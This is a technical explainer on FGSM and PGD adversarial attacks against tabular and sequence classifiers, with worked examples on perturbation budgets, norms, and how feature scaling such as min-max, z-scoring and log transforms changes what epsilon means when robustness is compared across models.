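# FGSM and PGD attacks on tabular and sequence classifiers: perturbation budgets, normalised features and comparing robustness across models

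## How do FGSM and PGD work, and what is a perturbation budget?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) create such inputs by using the model's gradients to search for the small change that most increases its loss. The perturbation budget, usually written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change they may make.

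*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM. PGD is an old optimisation method that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) turned into the standard attack. Both papers used images. Researchers have since run the same procedures on tables, sensor readings and text, often to measure a classifier's robustness with no real attacker in mind.

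An attack searches for disturbances that make a model fail, so it is better at finding rare failures than random noise, which is a simpler test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) shows that if a system fails on one random disturbance in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

### The classifier, the loss and the attacker

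A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers called features, and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. During training, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the true label $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of that probability.

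An attack differentiates the same loss used in training, but with respect to the input $x$ instead of the parameters $\theta$, which stay fixed. The resulting gradient, $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, has one entry per feature, and $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes as feature $i$ increases. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient.

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, wants and may change. In their plain form, FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker has the whole model, including its gradients. They are also untargeted, since any wrong label counts as success, and they act at test time, unlike poisoning, which tampers with the training data. Few real attackers have this much access, but that hardly matters for measuring worst-case robustness. As Carlini and colleagues point out, robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness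 to a black-box attacker, who sees only the model's outputs, but the reverse does not hold.

The attacker's task is then an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input and $\|\delta\|_p$ is its size under some norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three norms in common use:

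- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single feature. A budget of 0.1 lets every feature move by up to 0.1, all at once.
- $L_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, so a large move in one feature leaves less for the others.
- $L_0$ is the number of features changed, however far each of them moves.

The permitted inputs form a region around $x$ called the norm ball. For $L_\infty$ this is a box with sides of length $2\epsilon$, and for $L_2$ it is an ordinary ball of radius $\epsilon$. $L_0$ is not differentiable and works poorly with gradient methods, so FGSM and PGD mostly use $L_\infty$ or $L_2$.

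### FGSM: one step to the edge of the budget

For a neural network nobody can solve the maximisation exactly in reasonable time. FGSM replaces the loss with its tangent at $x$ and solves that problem instead. For a small $\delta$,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

The first term is fixed, so the attacker wants the sum as large as possible while each $|\delta_i|$ stays within $\epsilon$. The features do not compete for the budget under $L_\infty$, which means that each term can be maximised separately. If $g_i$ is positive, the best move is $+\epsilon$. If it is negative, the best move is $-\epsilon$. Either way the term contributes $\epsilon |g_i|$. So

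$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{predicted gain} = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon \|g\|_1.$$

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so a feature that barely affects the loss moves as far as the most influential one.

Under an $L_2$ budget, changing one feature more leaves less of the budget for the others. The best perturbation follows the gradient, $\delta = \epsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$, with a predicted gain of $\epsilon \|g\|_2$. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) records the name "Fast Gradient $L_2$" for this version. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives both the $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ versions from Hölder's inequality, which gives a best linear gain of $\epsilon \|g\|_q$ for an $L_p$ budget, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The gain therefore depends on the gradient's $L_1$ norm under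 an $L_\infty$ budget and on its $L_2$ norm under an $L_2$ budget.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that small changes to many features can add up to a large change in a model's output. In a linear model with $n$ features whose weights have average magnitude $m$, an FGSM step shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of features although no single feature moves by more than $\epsilon$. If the signs of the changes were random, they would mostly cancel, and with equal weights the typical shift would be about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. FGSM therefore shifts the score about 28 times as far as random noise for a small digit image with 784 pixels, but only about 4.5 times as far for a table with 20 columns. The accumulation that makes image classifiers so vulnerable is much weaker in a narrow table, so a budget that defeats an image classifier may have little effect there.

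They also argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, an explanation that has held up less well than the attack itself. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it exactly on piecewise-linear networks. Inputs and their FGSM counterparts lay in different linear pieces, and the networks were more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The linear approximation therefore still gives a useful attack direction, but it is an unreliable guide to how much the loss will increase.

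### An example small enough to check by hand

Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes. Take weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$, a bias of $-0.6$ and the input $x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5)$. The score is

$$1.2 - 0.4 + 0.25 - 0.6 = 0.45.$$

A positive score means class 1, which is the true label here, and the model gives it a probability of about 0.61.

The loss rises when the score falls, so the signs of its gradient are opposite to those of the weights, $(-1, +1, -1)$. FGSM lowers the first and third features by $\epsilon$ and raises the second by $\epsilon$, which reduces the score by $(2 + 1 + 0.5)\,\epsilon = 3.5\,\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the new input is $(0.5, 0.5, 0.4)$, the score is 0.10, and the label stays the same. The label changes once $\epsilon$ exceeds $0.45 / 3.5 \approx 0.129$.

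An $L_2$ attack can flip the label once its budget exceeds $0.45 / 2.29 \approx 0.196$, where $2.29 \approx \sqrt{5.25}$ is the Euclidean length of the weights. Changing a single feature is also enough to flip the label.

| Norm | Smallest change that reaches the boundary | Input at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 0.129 | (0.471, 0.529, 0.371) |
| $L_2$ | 0.196 | (0.429, 0.486, 0.457) |
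| $L_0$ | 1 feature | (0.375, 0.4, 0.5) |

An epsilon is meaningful only when its norm is stated. The $L_\infty$ figure of 0.129 is the largest change to any single feature, while the $L_2$ figure of 0.196 is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the larger $L_2$ figure doesn't show that the model is more robust under $L_2$. The $L_\infty$ solution has a Euclidean length of 0.223, which would exceed an $L_2$ budget of 0.2, and the $L_2$ solution moves its first feature by 0.171, which would exceed an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.13.

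For logistic regression, FGSM is exact, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, meaning that no other perturbation inside the box increases the loss more. The linear approximation still underestimates the increase, predicting 0.136 at $\epsilon = 0.1$ when the true value is 0.151. The direction is right because the loss depends on $x$ only through the score, and the signs of the weights are fixed. In a neural network, the signs of the gradient can change as $x$ changes, so FGSM may not be exact.

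### PGD: many small steps

A toy example shows how FGSM can fail. Suppose that along the direction FGSM picks, the score of the true class is $0.3 - 16t + 160t^2$, where $t$ is the distance moved. Extrapolating the initial slope over a budget of 0.1 gives a score of $-1.3$, but when FGSM moves the full distance, the score is back at 0.3. Halfway along, at $t = 0.05$, the score is $-0.1$ and the label has flipped. Two steps of 0.025, with the gradient recomputed before each, would have reached that point.

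PGD takes such steps. Its $L_\infty$ version runs as follows.

1. Start at a random point of the box around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point $x^t$ and take a small step of size $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign: $z = x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))$.
3. Project $z$ back into the budget. For $L_\infty$, that means cutting each feature back to the interval from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$.
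4. Clip each feature to its valid range, for instance 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, or until the model misclassifies the point.

Step 3 measures the budget from the original input, so the small steps cannot add up to a change larger than the budget. In the $L_2$ version, step 2 moves along the normalised gradient, and step 3 moves any point outside the ball straight back towards $x$ until its distance from $x$ is $\epsilon$. In both versions, range clipping cannot push the input over budget if the original input was valid, because clipping can then only bring a feature closer to its original value.

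Clipping does change which inputs the attack can reach, though. In the logistic regression, flipping the label by changing only the third feature would require lowering it by 0.9, from 0.5 to $-0.4$, which a range of 0 to 1 rules out. Clipping is also easy to leave out. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents a software library in which clipping FGSM's output to the valid range is a user-configured setting.

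The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) is closely related to PGD and slightly older. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced it as FGSM applied "multiple times with small step size", with clipping after each step. BIM starts at $x$ itself, so it gives the same result on every run. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, lists two differences between the methods: PGD's random start and its explicit projection. Under $L_\infty$, only the random start is a real difference, because BIM's clipping is the projection. Researchers use these names loosely (Mądry and colleagues themselves describe multi-step FGSM as essentially PGD), so it is worth checking whether an experiment labelled "PGD" began at a random point.

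Kurakin and colleagues compared FGSM with BIM, which takes several steps instead of one, by attacking Google's image classifier Inception v3 on 50,000 photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets, and accuracy then stayed roughly level until $\epsilon = 32$. FGSM may not benefit from a larger budget because it always moves every pixel by the full amount and never tries points inside the box. A perfect attack would never do worse with a larger budget, since the larger box contains the smaller one. At budgets below 48, BIM reduced accuracy more than FGSM did, and with finer changes to the image.

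Mądry and colleagues compared the two attacks on networks hardened by adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly. With a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. The model and budget were the same throughout, so the ten-point gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD comes entirely from how the attacks search for a perturbation. The researchers also found that networks trained only on FGSM examples at large budgets had no robustness against PGD.

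To support PGD as the standard attack, they also restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of ten or so images and ran it until the loss levelled off. The end points were far apart but had nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from two image datasets and doesn't guarantee the same result on tabular data, or with too few steps or a badly chosen step size.

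A less well-known forerunner of PGD came from malware detection rather than image recognition. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradient descent to attack detectors of malicious PDF files. They capped the distance and projected any step that exceeded the cap back within it. Their data was a table with about 100 columns, each counting how often a keyword occurred in a file. The budget was the number of keywords the attacker could add. Removing keywords tends to break a PDF, so the counts could only go up. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear detector.

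### A fixed budget or the smallest change

FGSM and PGD fix a perturbation budget and try to increase the model's loss as much as possible within it. Other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. He et al. call the first kind bounded and the second unbounded.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approximates the classifier as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. If the classifier really is linear, one step is enough, and in the example above its length is 0.196. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the size of the change plus a constant $c$ times a penalty that drops to zero once the model misclassifies the input, and it searches for the best $c$. The attack is slow; when comparing penalty functions, they tried 20 values of $c$ for each input, with 10,000 optimisation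 steps for each value.

On one digit-recognition network, DeepFool's average perturbation was a fifth of the size of FGSM's. Some of that gap arises because the comparison used Euclidean length, which DeepFool minimises and FGSM does not. Carlini and Wagner describe FGSM more fairly when they say it "was designed to be *fast*, rather than optimal".

If we knew the smallest successful change to each test input, we could calculate the model's accuracy under attack at any budget $\epsilon$ as the share of inputs for which that change exceeds $\epsilon$. A fixed-budget attack gives the accuracy at only one budget, but usually takes much less computation than finding the smallest changes.

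### From attacked inputs to a score

Researchers summarise the results of a fixed-budget attack with two numbers. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model misclassifies.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers, states that robust accuracy and attack success rate add up to 1 only when the attack starts from inputs the model had classified correctly. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test rows right and an attack flips 360 of those. Robust accuracy over the whole test set is 54%, and the success rate over the 900 rows is 40%, so the two sum to 94%. If the 100 rows that were wrong from the start also count as successes, the success rate becomes 46% of all 1,000 rows. Papers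 differ on whether the original input must be classified correctly, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless the paper states the denominator.

Both figures can overstate robustness, especially when the attack is weak. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack may have missed one, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

### Why the budget looked simple on images

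On images, one number could serve as the budget for every feature because all pixels share the same range and unit, so a change of 8 out of 255 means much the same anywhere in the picture. Pixel values are also close enough to continuous that a small step is nearly always possible, and people can check the result by eye. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments to $\epsilon \le 16$ because viewers perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half of its range can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell them apart. Goodfellow and colleagues also argued for small budgets on the grounds that an 8-bit image discards differences below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should ignore them too.

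Even for images, a norm is only a convenient stand-in for what people notice. Carlini and Wagner say that no norm matches human perception perfectly. Most of the rationale for using one doesn't apply to tables, where columns have different units and ranges, some hold categories, and there is no human viewer whose perception could set the limit. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan application in which "employed" becomes "unemployed". This changes only one feature, the smallest possible change under $L_0$, but it may well make rejection the right answer, in which case a model that rejects the application has made no mistake.

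FGSM's arithmetic also works on time series because the readings are numbers, although the channels may again have different units. Text is harder to attack this way because words are discrete, so moving a word's embedding a small step along the gradient generally gives a vector that doesn't correspond to any word.

Units cause a problem even in the logistic regression. If its first feature is annual income divided by 100,000 and its second is age divided by 100, an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.129 lets the attacker change income by up to 12,900 and age by up to 12.9 years, and the two changes count as equally large.

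## What does epsilon measure once the features have been normalised?

Normalisation puts features on comparable scales before training. Dividing income by 100,000 and age by 100 is a crude version; in practice a program computes the divisors from the data. When an attack runs on the rescaled features, an epsilon of 0.1 corresponds to a different change in each column's original units, and the size of that change depends on which scaler the researchers chose.

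### From scaled units back to original units

Two scalers are in common use. Min-max scaling subtracts a feature's smallest training value and divides by its range, so the training data run from 0 to 1. Standardisation, or z-scoring, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Both have the form

$$z_j = \frac{x_j - c_j}{s_j},$$

where $c_j$ is the minimum or the mean and $s_j$ is the range or the standard deviation. When an attack changes $x_j$ to $x'_j$, the centre $c_j$ cancels:

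$$z'_j - z_j = \frac{x'_j - x_j}{s_j}.$$

So $|z'_j - z_j| \le \epsilon$ exactly when $|x'_j - x_j| \le \epsilon s_j$. A box of radius $\epsilon$ in normalised feature space is therefore a box in the original units with radius $\epsilon s_j$ along each feature $j$.

Suppose a table of customers has incomes with a range of 1,000,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000, and ages with a range of 72 years and a standard deviation of 13. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attacker may make these changes:

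| Feature | Range | Standard deviation | Largest change, min-max | Largest change, z-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Age (years) | 72 | 13 | 7.2 | 1.3 |

Min-max scaling allows 50 times as large a change in income as z-scoring does, but only about 5.5 times as large a change in age, so no single factor converts one budget into the other. Raising the z-scored budget to 5 would match the income change of 100,000, but it would also let a customer's age change by 65 years. Raising it to 0.55 would match the age change, but income could then change by only about 11,000. A common factor exists only when the ratio of range to standard deviation is the same for every feature.

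Images come close to that case because all pixels in a colour channel usually share one scaler. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of attacks on classifiers of financial charts drawn as images, states its budgets in raw pixel values from 0 to 1 and converts both epsilon and the step size when a model takes standardised inputs. If all pixels share a standard deviation of 0.25, the conversion divides both by 0.25.

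Work on tables uses both scalers. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for fraud and credit-risk models, standardises the numerical columns and sets epsilon to 0.1 by default, which would mean 2,000 of income and 1.3 years of age in the example. One of the defences it tests clips any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the mean. A change of 0.1 standard deviations can push a value past that limit only if the value was already more than 2.9 standard deviations from the mean. The defence therefore hardly ever acts on these attacks, which helps explain why Zeng and colleagues found it unreliable.

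Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, works with min-max-scaled features instead. A budget of 0.05 is then 5% of each feature's range, which is 0.05 for a yes-or-no flag but can be thousands of bytes for a byte count.

Some comparisons are valid even when we don't know what epsilon means in the original units. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses five $L_\infty$ budgets from 0.05 to 0.50 in standardised space and gives random noise the same budget as the optimised attack. If the attack does more damage than the noise on a given dataset, the scaler can't explain the difference, because both had the same limits on each feature. Comparing two datasets at $\epsilon = 0.1$ is much less reliable, since a standard deviation may be a trivial change in one and an enormous change in the other.

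He and colleagues run their bounded attacks at budgets from 0.01 to 1.0. In min-max space, a budget of 1.0 would let the attacker replace any training value with any other, while in z-scored space it would limit each feature's change to one standard deviation. Their benchmark also reports sensitivity, which divides the change in each numerical feature by that feature's standard deviation and adds up the results. This puts attacks from different spaces on one scale. If both features in the example move by the full amount, the sensitivity is 0.2 for the z-scored budget and about 5.6 for the min-max budget, although epsilon is 0.1 for both. Because sensitivity is a sum, it also rises with the number of numerical columns.

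The simplest safeguard is to print a few attacked rows in original units. He et al. do this for a record from the German Credit dataset. The attack changes the loan term from 24 to 31.3 months, the loan amount from 2,384 to 4,606 marks, and the applicant's age from 64 to 58.6 years. They describe such changes as minor, although the loan amount nearly doubles.

The valid range needs converting as well. The default bounds in SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.advlib_attacks.advlib_pgd*, a wrapper for PGD, are 0 and 1. These suit min-max features, but a large share of z-scored values are negative. If an attack clips after it projects, a value of −1.5 moves to 0, a change 15 times as large as a budget of 0.1 allows. The attack then looks stronger than it is. For z-scored data, the right bounds are each feature's smallest and largest allowed values after z-scoring, which differ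 from column to column.

### Outliers, skewed features and curved transforms

A feature's range depends only on its smallest and largest values in the training data. Suppose the example table has 10,000 customers with a mean income of 30,000 and a lowest income of 0, and the two highest incomes are 1,000,000 and 200,000. Deleting the top earner cuts the range to 200,000, so the min-max radius for income falls from 100,000 to 20,000. The standard deviation falls only from 20,000 to about 17,500, so the z-scored radius falls from 2,000 to about 1,750.

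Some pipelines divide by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which a single outlier barely affects. This scaling fails for a column such as capital gains, where most entries are zero, because the interquartile range is also zero.

A skewed feature raises a different difficulty. Min-max scaling and z-scoring give every row the same radius, and a radius of 2,000 is 20% of an income of 10,000 but 0.2% of an income of 1,000,000. Many pipelines therefore take logarithms before scaling. If $\varphi_j$ is any increasing transform applied before the division by $s_j$, the attacker can reach every value between

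$$\varphi_j^{-1}\big(\varphi_j(x_j) - \epsilon s_j\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi_j^{-1}\big(\varphi_j(x_j) + \epsilon s_j\big).$$

For small budgets, the radius is roughly $\epsilon s_j / \varphi_j'(x_j)$. With a natural logarithm, $\varphi_j'(x_j) = 1/x_j$, so the radius is proportional to $x_j$ and the budget limits the percentage change. Suppose the natural logarithm of income has a standard deviation of 0.8. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, an attack can then raise an income by up to 8.3% or lower it by up to 7.7%. It can add about 1,700 to an income of 20,000 and about 41,600 to an income of 500,000.

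Zero has no logarithm, so programmers often use $\log(1+x)$ for incomes. With the same standard deviation of 0.8, an attack could then raise an income of zero by at most 0.08 of a currency unit. This leaves the feature almost fixed for the people whose income might be easiest to misstate.

A quantile transform replaces each value with its rank among the training values, scaled to run from 0 to 1. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can move a customer's income up or down by ten percentile points. In the middle of the distribution, where incomes are close together, that may be a change of a few thousand. At the 95th percentile, the attacker can raise the income to the maximum, which is 1,000,000 in this table.

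None of these transforms is wrong in itself. A percentage limit may describe what an attacker can do to an income better than a fixed amount does. But people usually choose a transform because it helps training, and the shape of the attack region is a side effect.

### The same model can look robust or fragile

For a linear score the effect of the scaler is easy to calculate exactly. Write the score in original units as

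$$f(x) = b + \sum_j v_j x_j.$$

An attack changes it by $\sum_j v_j \delta_j$, where $|\delta_j| \le \epsilon s_j$. As in the derivation of FGSM, the attacker can maximise each term separately, here with $\delta_j = \epsilon s_j \,\mathrm{sign}(v_j)$, so the worst change is exactly

$$\epsilon \sum_j s_j |v_j|.$$

The weight of feature $j$ in scaled space is $w_j = s_j v_j$, so the sum is the $L_1$ norm of $w$.

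For example, a credit score might have a weight of 0.00001 per unit of income and 0.05 per year of age. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the worst change in the score is $0.1 \times (10 + 3.6) = 1.36$ under min-max scaling and $0.1 \times (0.2 + 0.65) = 0.085$ under z-scoring. An attack could therefore cost an applicant whose score is 0.5 above the threshold the loan under min-max scaling but not under z-scoring, even though the function that maps income and age to a decision is identical. Income accounts for 74% of the worst change under min-max scaling, while age accounts for 76% under z-scoring.

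Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, analyse the same effect in regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. For a budget of $\epsilon$ in the $L_p$ norm and weights $\beta$, they prove that the worst squared error on a data point is

$$\big(|y - x^\top\beta| + \epsilon \|\beta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

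Dividing every input by a constant $\eta > 1$ and multiplying every weight by $\eta$ leaves the predictions and the ordinary error unchanged. But $\|\beta\|_q$ becomes $\eta$ times as large, so the error under attack goes up. Ribeiro and Schön show that this is equivalent to leaving the data alone and multiplying the budget by $\eta$. If the ordinary error on a point is 0.2, the $L_1$ norm of the weights is 3 and the $L_\infty$ budget is 0.1, the worst error before squaring is 0.5. Halving the inputs and doubling the weights raises it to 0.8, as doubling the budget would.

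They study what happens as the number of features $m$ grows, under two plausible scalings. Dividing the inputs by $\sqrt{m}$ keeps the typical Euclidean length of an input constant, while dividing by $\sqrt{\log m}$ keeps its typical largest entry constant. For the linear fit with the smallest weights, the $L_2$ norm of the weights levels off under the first scaling and shrinks towards zero under the second. The $L_1$ norm, which governs $L_\infty$ attacks, grows like $\sqrt{m}$ under the first and only like $\sqrt{\log m}$ under the second. (The $L_1$ results rest partly on a conjecture that they support with simulations.) So whether more features make the model fragile can depend on the norm and the scaling of the columns, even for the same fits.

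One of their examples shows how misleading a fixed epsilon can be. Each of $m$ features equals the target divided by $\sqrt{m}$, plus noise with variance $1/m$, and the target itself has variance 1. The best predictor gives every feature a weight of $1/\sqrt{m}$. As $m$ grows, its ordinary error tends to zero, but its error under a fixed $L_\infty$ budget grows without limit. However, each feature's standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/m}$, which shrinks as $m$ grows, so a budget of 0.1 is 0.7 standard deviations with 100 features and 7 with 10,000. If the budget is instead 0.1 standard deviations, the formula for the worst change gives $0.1 \times m \times \sqrt{2/m} \times 1/\sqrt{m} \approx 0.14$ for every $m$, so the error under attack no longer grows without limit.

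These calculations hold the model's function fixed, but a neural network trained on z-scored data usually learns a different function from one trained on min-max data. A gap in robustness between the two trained models therefore reflects both the different functions and the different budgets.

### FGSM keeps its signs, but an L2 step changes direction

By the chain rule, the gradient in scaled space is

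$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = s_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}.$$

Since $s_j$ is positive, each gradient entry keeps its sign. FGSM uses only the signs, so at a given input it raises and lowers the same features whichever scaler the pipeline uses. The scaler affects only how far each feature moves. The same holds for each $L_\infty$ step of PGD. A PGD attack visits the same points in either space if both its radii and its step sizes are converted feature by feature. Converting only the radii makes the paths differ after the first step.

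An $L_2$ attack also uses the sizes of the gradient entries. Let $g_j$ be the gradient in original units. A step of length $\epsilon$ in scaled space moves feature $j$ by $\epsilon s_j g_j / \|s \odot g\|_2$, where $s \odot g$ is the vector with entries $s_j g_j$. Converting back to original units multiplies this by $s_j$ once more:

$$\delta_j = \epsilon\, \frac{s_j^2\, g_j}{\|s \odot g\|_2}.$$

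Each feature's scale $s_j$ enters the $L_2$ step squared, so the step's direction in original units depends strongly on the scaler. For the credit score, an $L_2$ step of 0.1 towards rejection lowers income by about 94,000 and age by 2.4 years under min-max scaling, but by about 590 and 1.2 years under z-scoring. The min-max attack is almost entirely on income, which falls by nearly 39,000 for each year of age, compared with about 470 under z-scoring. In original units the $L_2$ ball is an ellipsoid, stretched along features with large $s_j$.

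### How the number of features enters

The corners of an $L_\infty$ box of radius $\epsilon$ are at a Euclidean distance of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ from its centre, where $d$ is the number of features, so an $L_2$ ball must have at least that radius to contain the box. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, this minimum radius is 0.22 with 5 features and 1.02 with 105.

A fixed $L_2$ budget, spread evenly, therefore allows a smaller change to each feature as the number of features grows. With a budget of 0.5, an attack can move each of 5 features by 0.22, but each of 105 features by only 0.05. With 5 features, the $L_2$ ball contains the whole box of radius 0.1, but with 105 features the box's corners lie well outside the ball.

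Preprocessing can widen a table by this much without adding information, because a categorical field with 100 values often becomes 100 columns. In the datasets that Zeng and colleagues use, preprocessing turns 11 columns into 75 for a set of simulated card payments and 63 into 188 for a set of loans, but leaves a third dataset at 30. To contain the same box, the $L_2$ radius would have to grow by a factor of 2.6 for the payments and 1.7 for the loans, and would not change for the third dataset.

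Containing the box is a strict requirement, though, and it isn't always the fairest way to match two budgets. For a linear score with scaled weights $w$, an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ changes the score by up to $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ and an $L_2$ budget of $r$ by up to $r\|w\|_2$. They do equal damage when $r = \epsilon\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$. Ribeiro and Schön use the standard inequality

$$\|w\|_2 \le \|w\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|w\|_2,$$

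from which it follows that the matching radius lies somewhere between $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. It is $\epsilon$ if one feature carries all the weight, and $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ if every feature carries the same weight. Two models trained on the same 105 columns can therefore need different $L_2$ budgets to match one $L_\infty$ budget. It is safer to report results for each norm separately than to look for an exchange rate.

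### Comparing models that use different scalers

Suppose one research group min-max scales its inputs for a neural network, a second z-scores them for a transformer, and a third takes logarithms first. Attacking all three models at $\epsilon = 0.1$ in their own input spaces would test each against a different attacker, because the same $\epsilon$ would allow different changes to the original features.

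1. Choose one reference space, such as the original units, and one radius $r_j$ for each feature.
2. Put each model's scaler inside the model. If $\varphi$ is the scaler and $f$ the trained network, attack the composite $F(x) = f(\varphi(x))$.
3. Differentiate through the scaler, so that the attack gets the gradient with respect to $x$. For min-max scaling and z-scoring this only divides each gradient entry by $s_j$.

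The attack then moves each feature by a fraction of $r_j$ in the direction of its gradient's sign and clips it to the interval from $x_j - r_j$ to $x_j + r_j$. For $L_2$ attacks, $u_j = x_j / r_j$ are useful reference coordinates. Every feature then has a radius of 1, and the squared scales that distorted the direction are the same for all models.

With min-max scaling or z-scoring, an equivalent shortcut is to leave the attack in the model's input space and give it a vector of budgets, $\epsilon_j = r_j / s_j$. If the agreed radii are 2,000 for income and 2 years for age, the vector is (0.002, 0.028) for the min-max model and (0.1, 0.154) for the z-scored one. An attack library that accepts only a single number for epsilon cannot take either vector. The shortcut does not work for log or quantile transforms, because the interval in scaled space then depends on the row and is asymmetric.

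Scalers often run in a separate data-preparation program that doesn't record gradients, so moving one inside the model means rebuilding it as a first layer with fixed constants. A quantile transform needs extra care because it is typically flat beyond the training range. The gradient there is zero, so the attack gets no direction for that feature even if the model depends on it.

The constants in that layer should come from the training data alone. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), a system for attacking neural classifiers of tables, normalises its inputs with training statistics, as is standard. The usual reason is to keep test data from leaking into training, but attacks add another. If the scaler is also fitted to the test rows and one of them has an income of 5,000,000, the range grows fivefold, and so does the change in income that a given epsilon allows.

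Refitting the scaler on the attacked rows can even cancel the attack. In a linear model, FGSM shifts all rows of one class by the same vector. Z-scoring those rows with their own new mean subtracts that shift, so the model appears perfectly robust. A similar problem occurs with time series when a pipeline normalises each series by its own statistics.

A scaler fitted only on training data can produce test values outside the range from 0 to 1. In the example, an income of 1,200,000 becomes 1.2. Clipping it to 1 changes the input by 0.2 before the attack starts, so an evaluation should either widen the bounds for such rows or apply the same clipping when it measures ordinary accuracy.

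### Budgets on raw fields

Even in their original units, a model's input features may not be quantities an attacker sets directly. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) describes a card-fraud detector at the company Feedzai with about 250 engineered features. A fraudster chooses the amount, the time and the card, but the detector receives quantities computed from these and from other transactions, such as the number of payments with the card in the last 24 hours.

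A box around the engineered features contains points that no fraudster could reach. Raising the 24-hour payment count from 5 to 12, for example, would require moving several other payments into the window, which would change other features as well. The box also leaves out points that are easy to reach, since switching to a new stolen card resets the count to 1.

Some engineered features are already normalised. Melo and colleagues mention one that z-scores a payment against the card's average and standard deviation over the past week. Ignoring the payment's own small effect on those statistics, a budget of 0.1 on this feature lets the payment change by 0.50 if the card's standard deviation is 5, and by 50 if it is 500.

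They solve this by perturbing the raw fields and propagating each change through the feature engineering. Some updates are exact. For example, if a card has spent 1,200 in the last hour and the attacker cuts the current payment from 100 to 50, the new total is 1,150. Recomputing time windows is slow, so they approximate the features that depend on them. For busy groups, such as all payments to a large merchant, they look up the average value in the hour the payment moved to. For small groups, they train a regression model to predict the change and drop the features it predicts badly.

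The budget applies to the raw fields too. It is a sum of costs, with a maximum of 100, that Melo and colleagues set after interviewing fraud experts. The costs for amount and time are logarithmic, so they limit ratios more than differences. The formula uses the same constant for increases and decreases, so cutting a payment to 2% of its size costs about 2.4 times as much as making it five times larger. Melo and colleagues call their values illustrative, and another bank might choose others. But a reader can dispute the cost assigned to switching cards, which is hard to do with a limit of 0.1 standard deviations on a weekly average.

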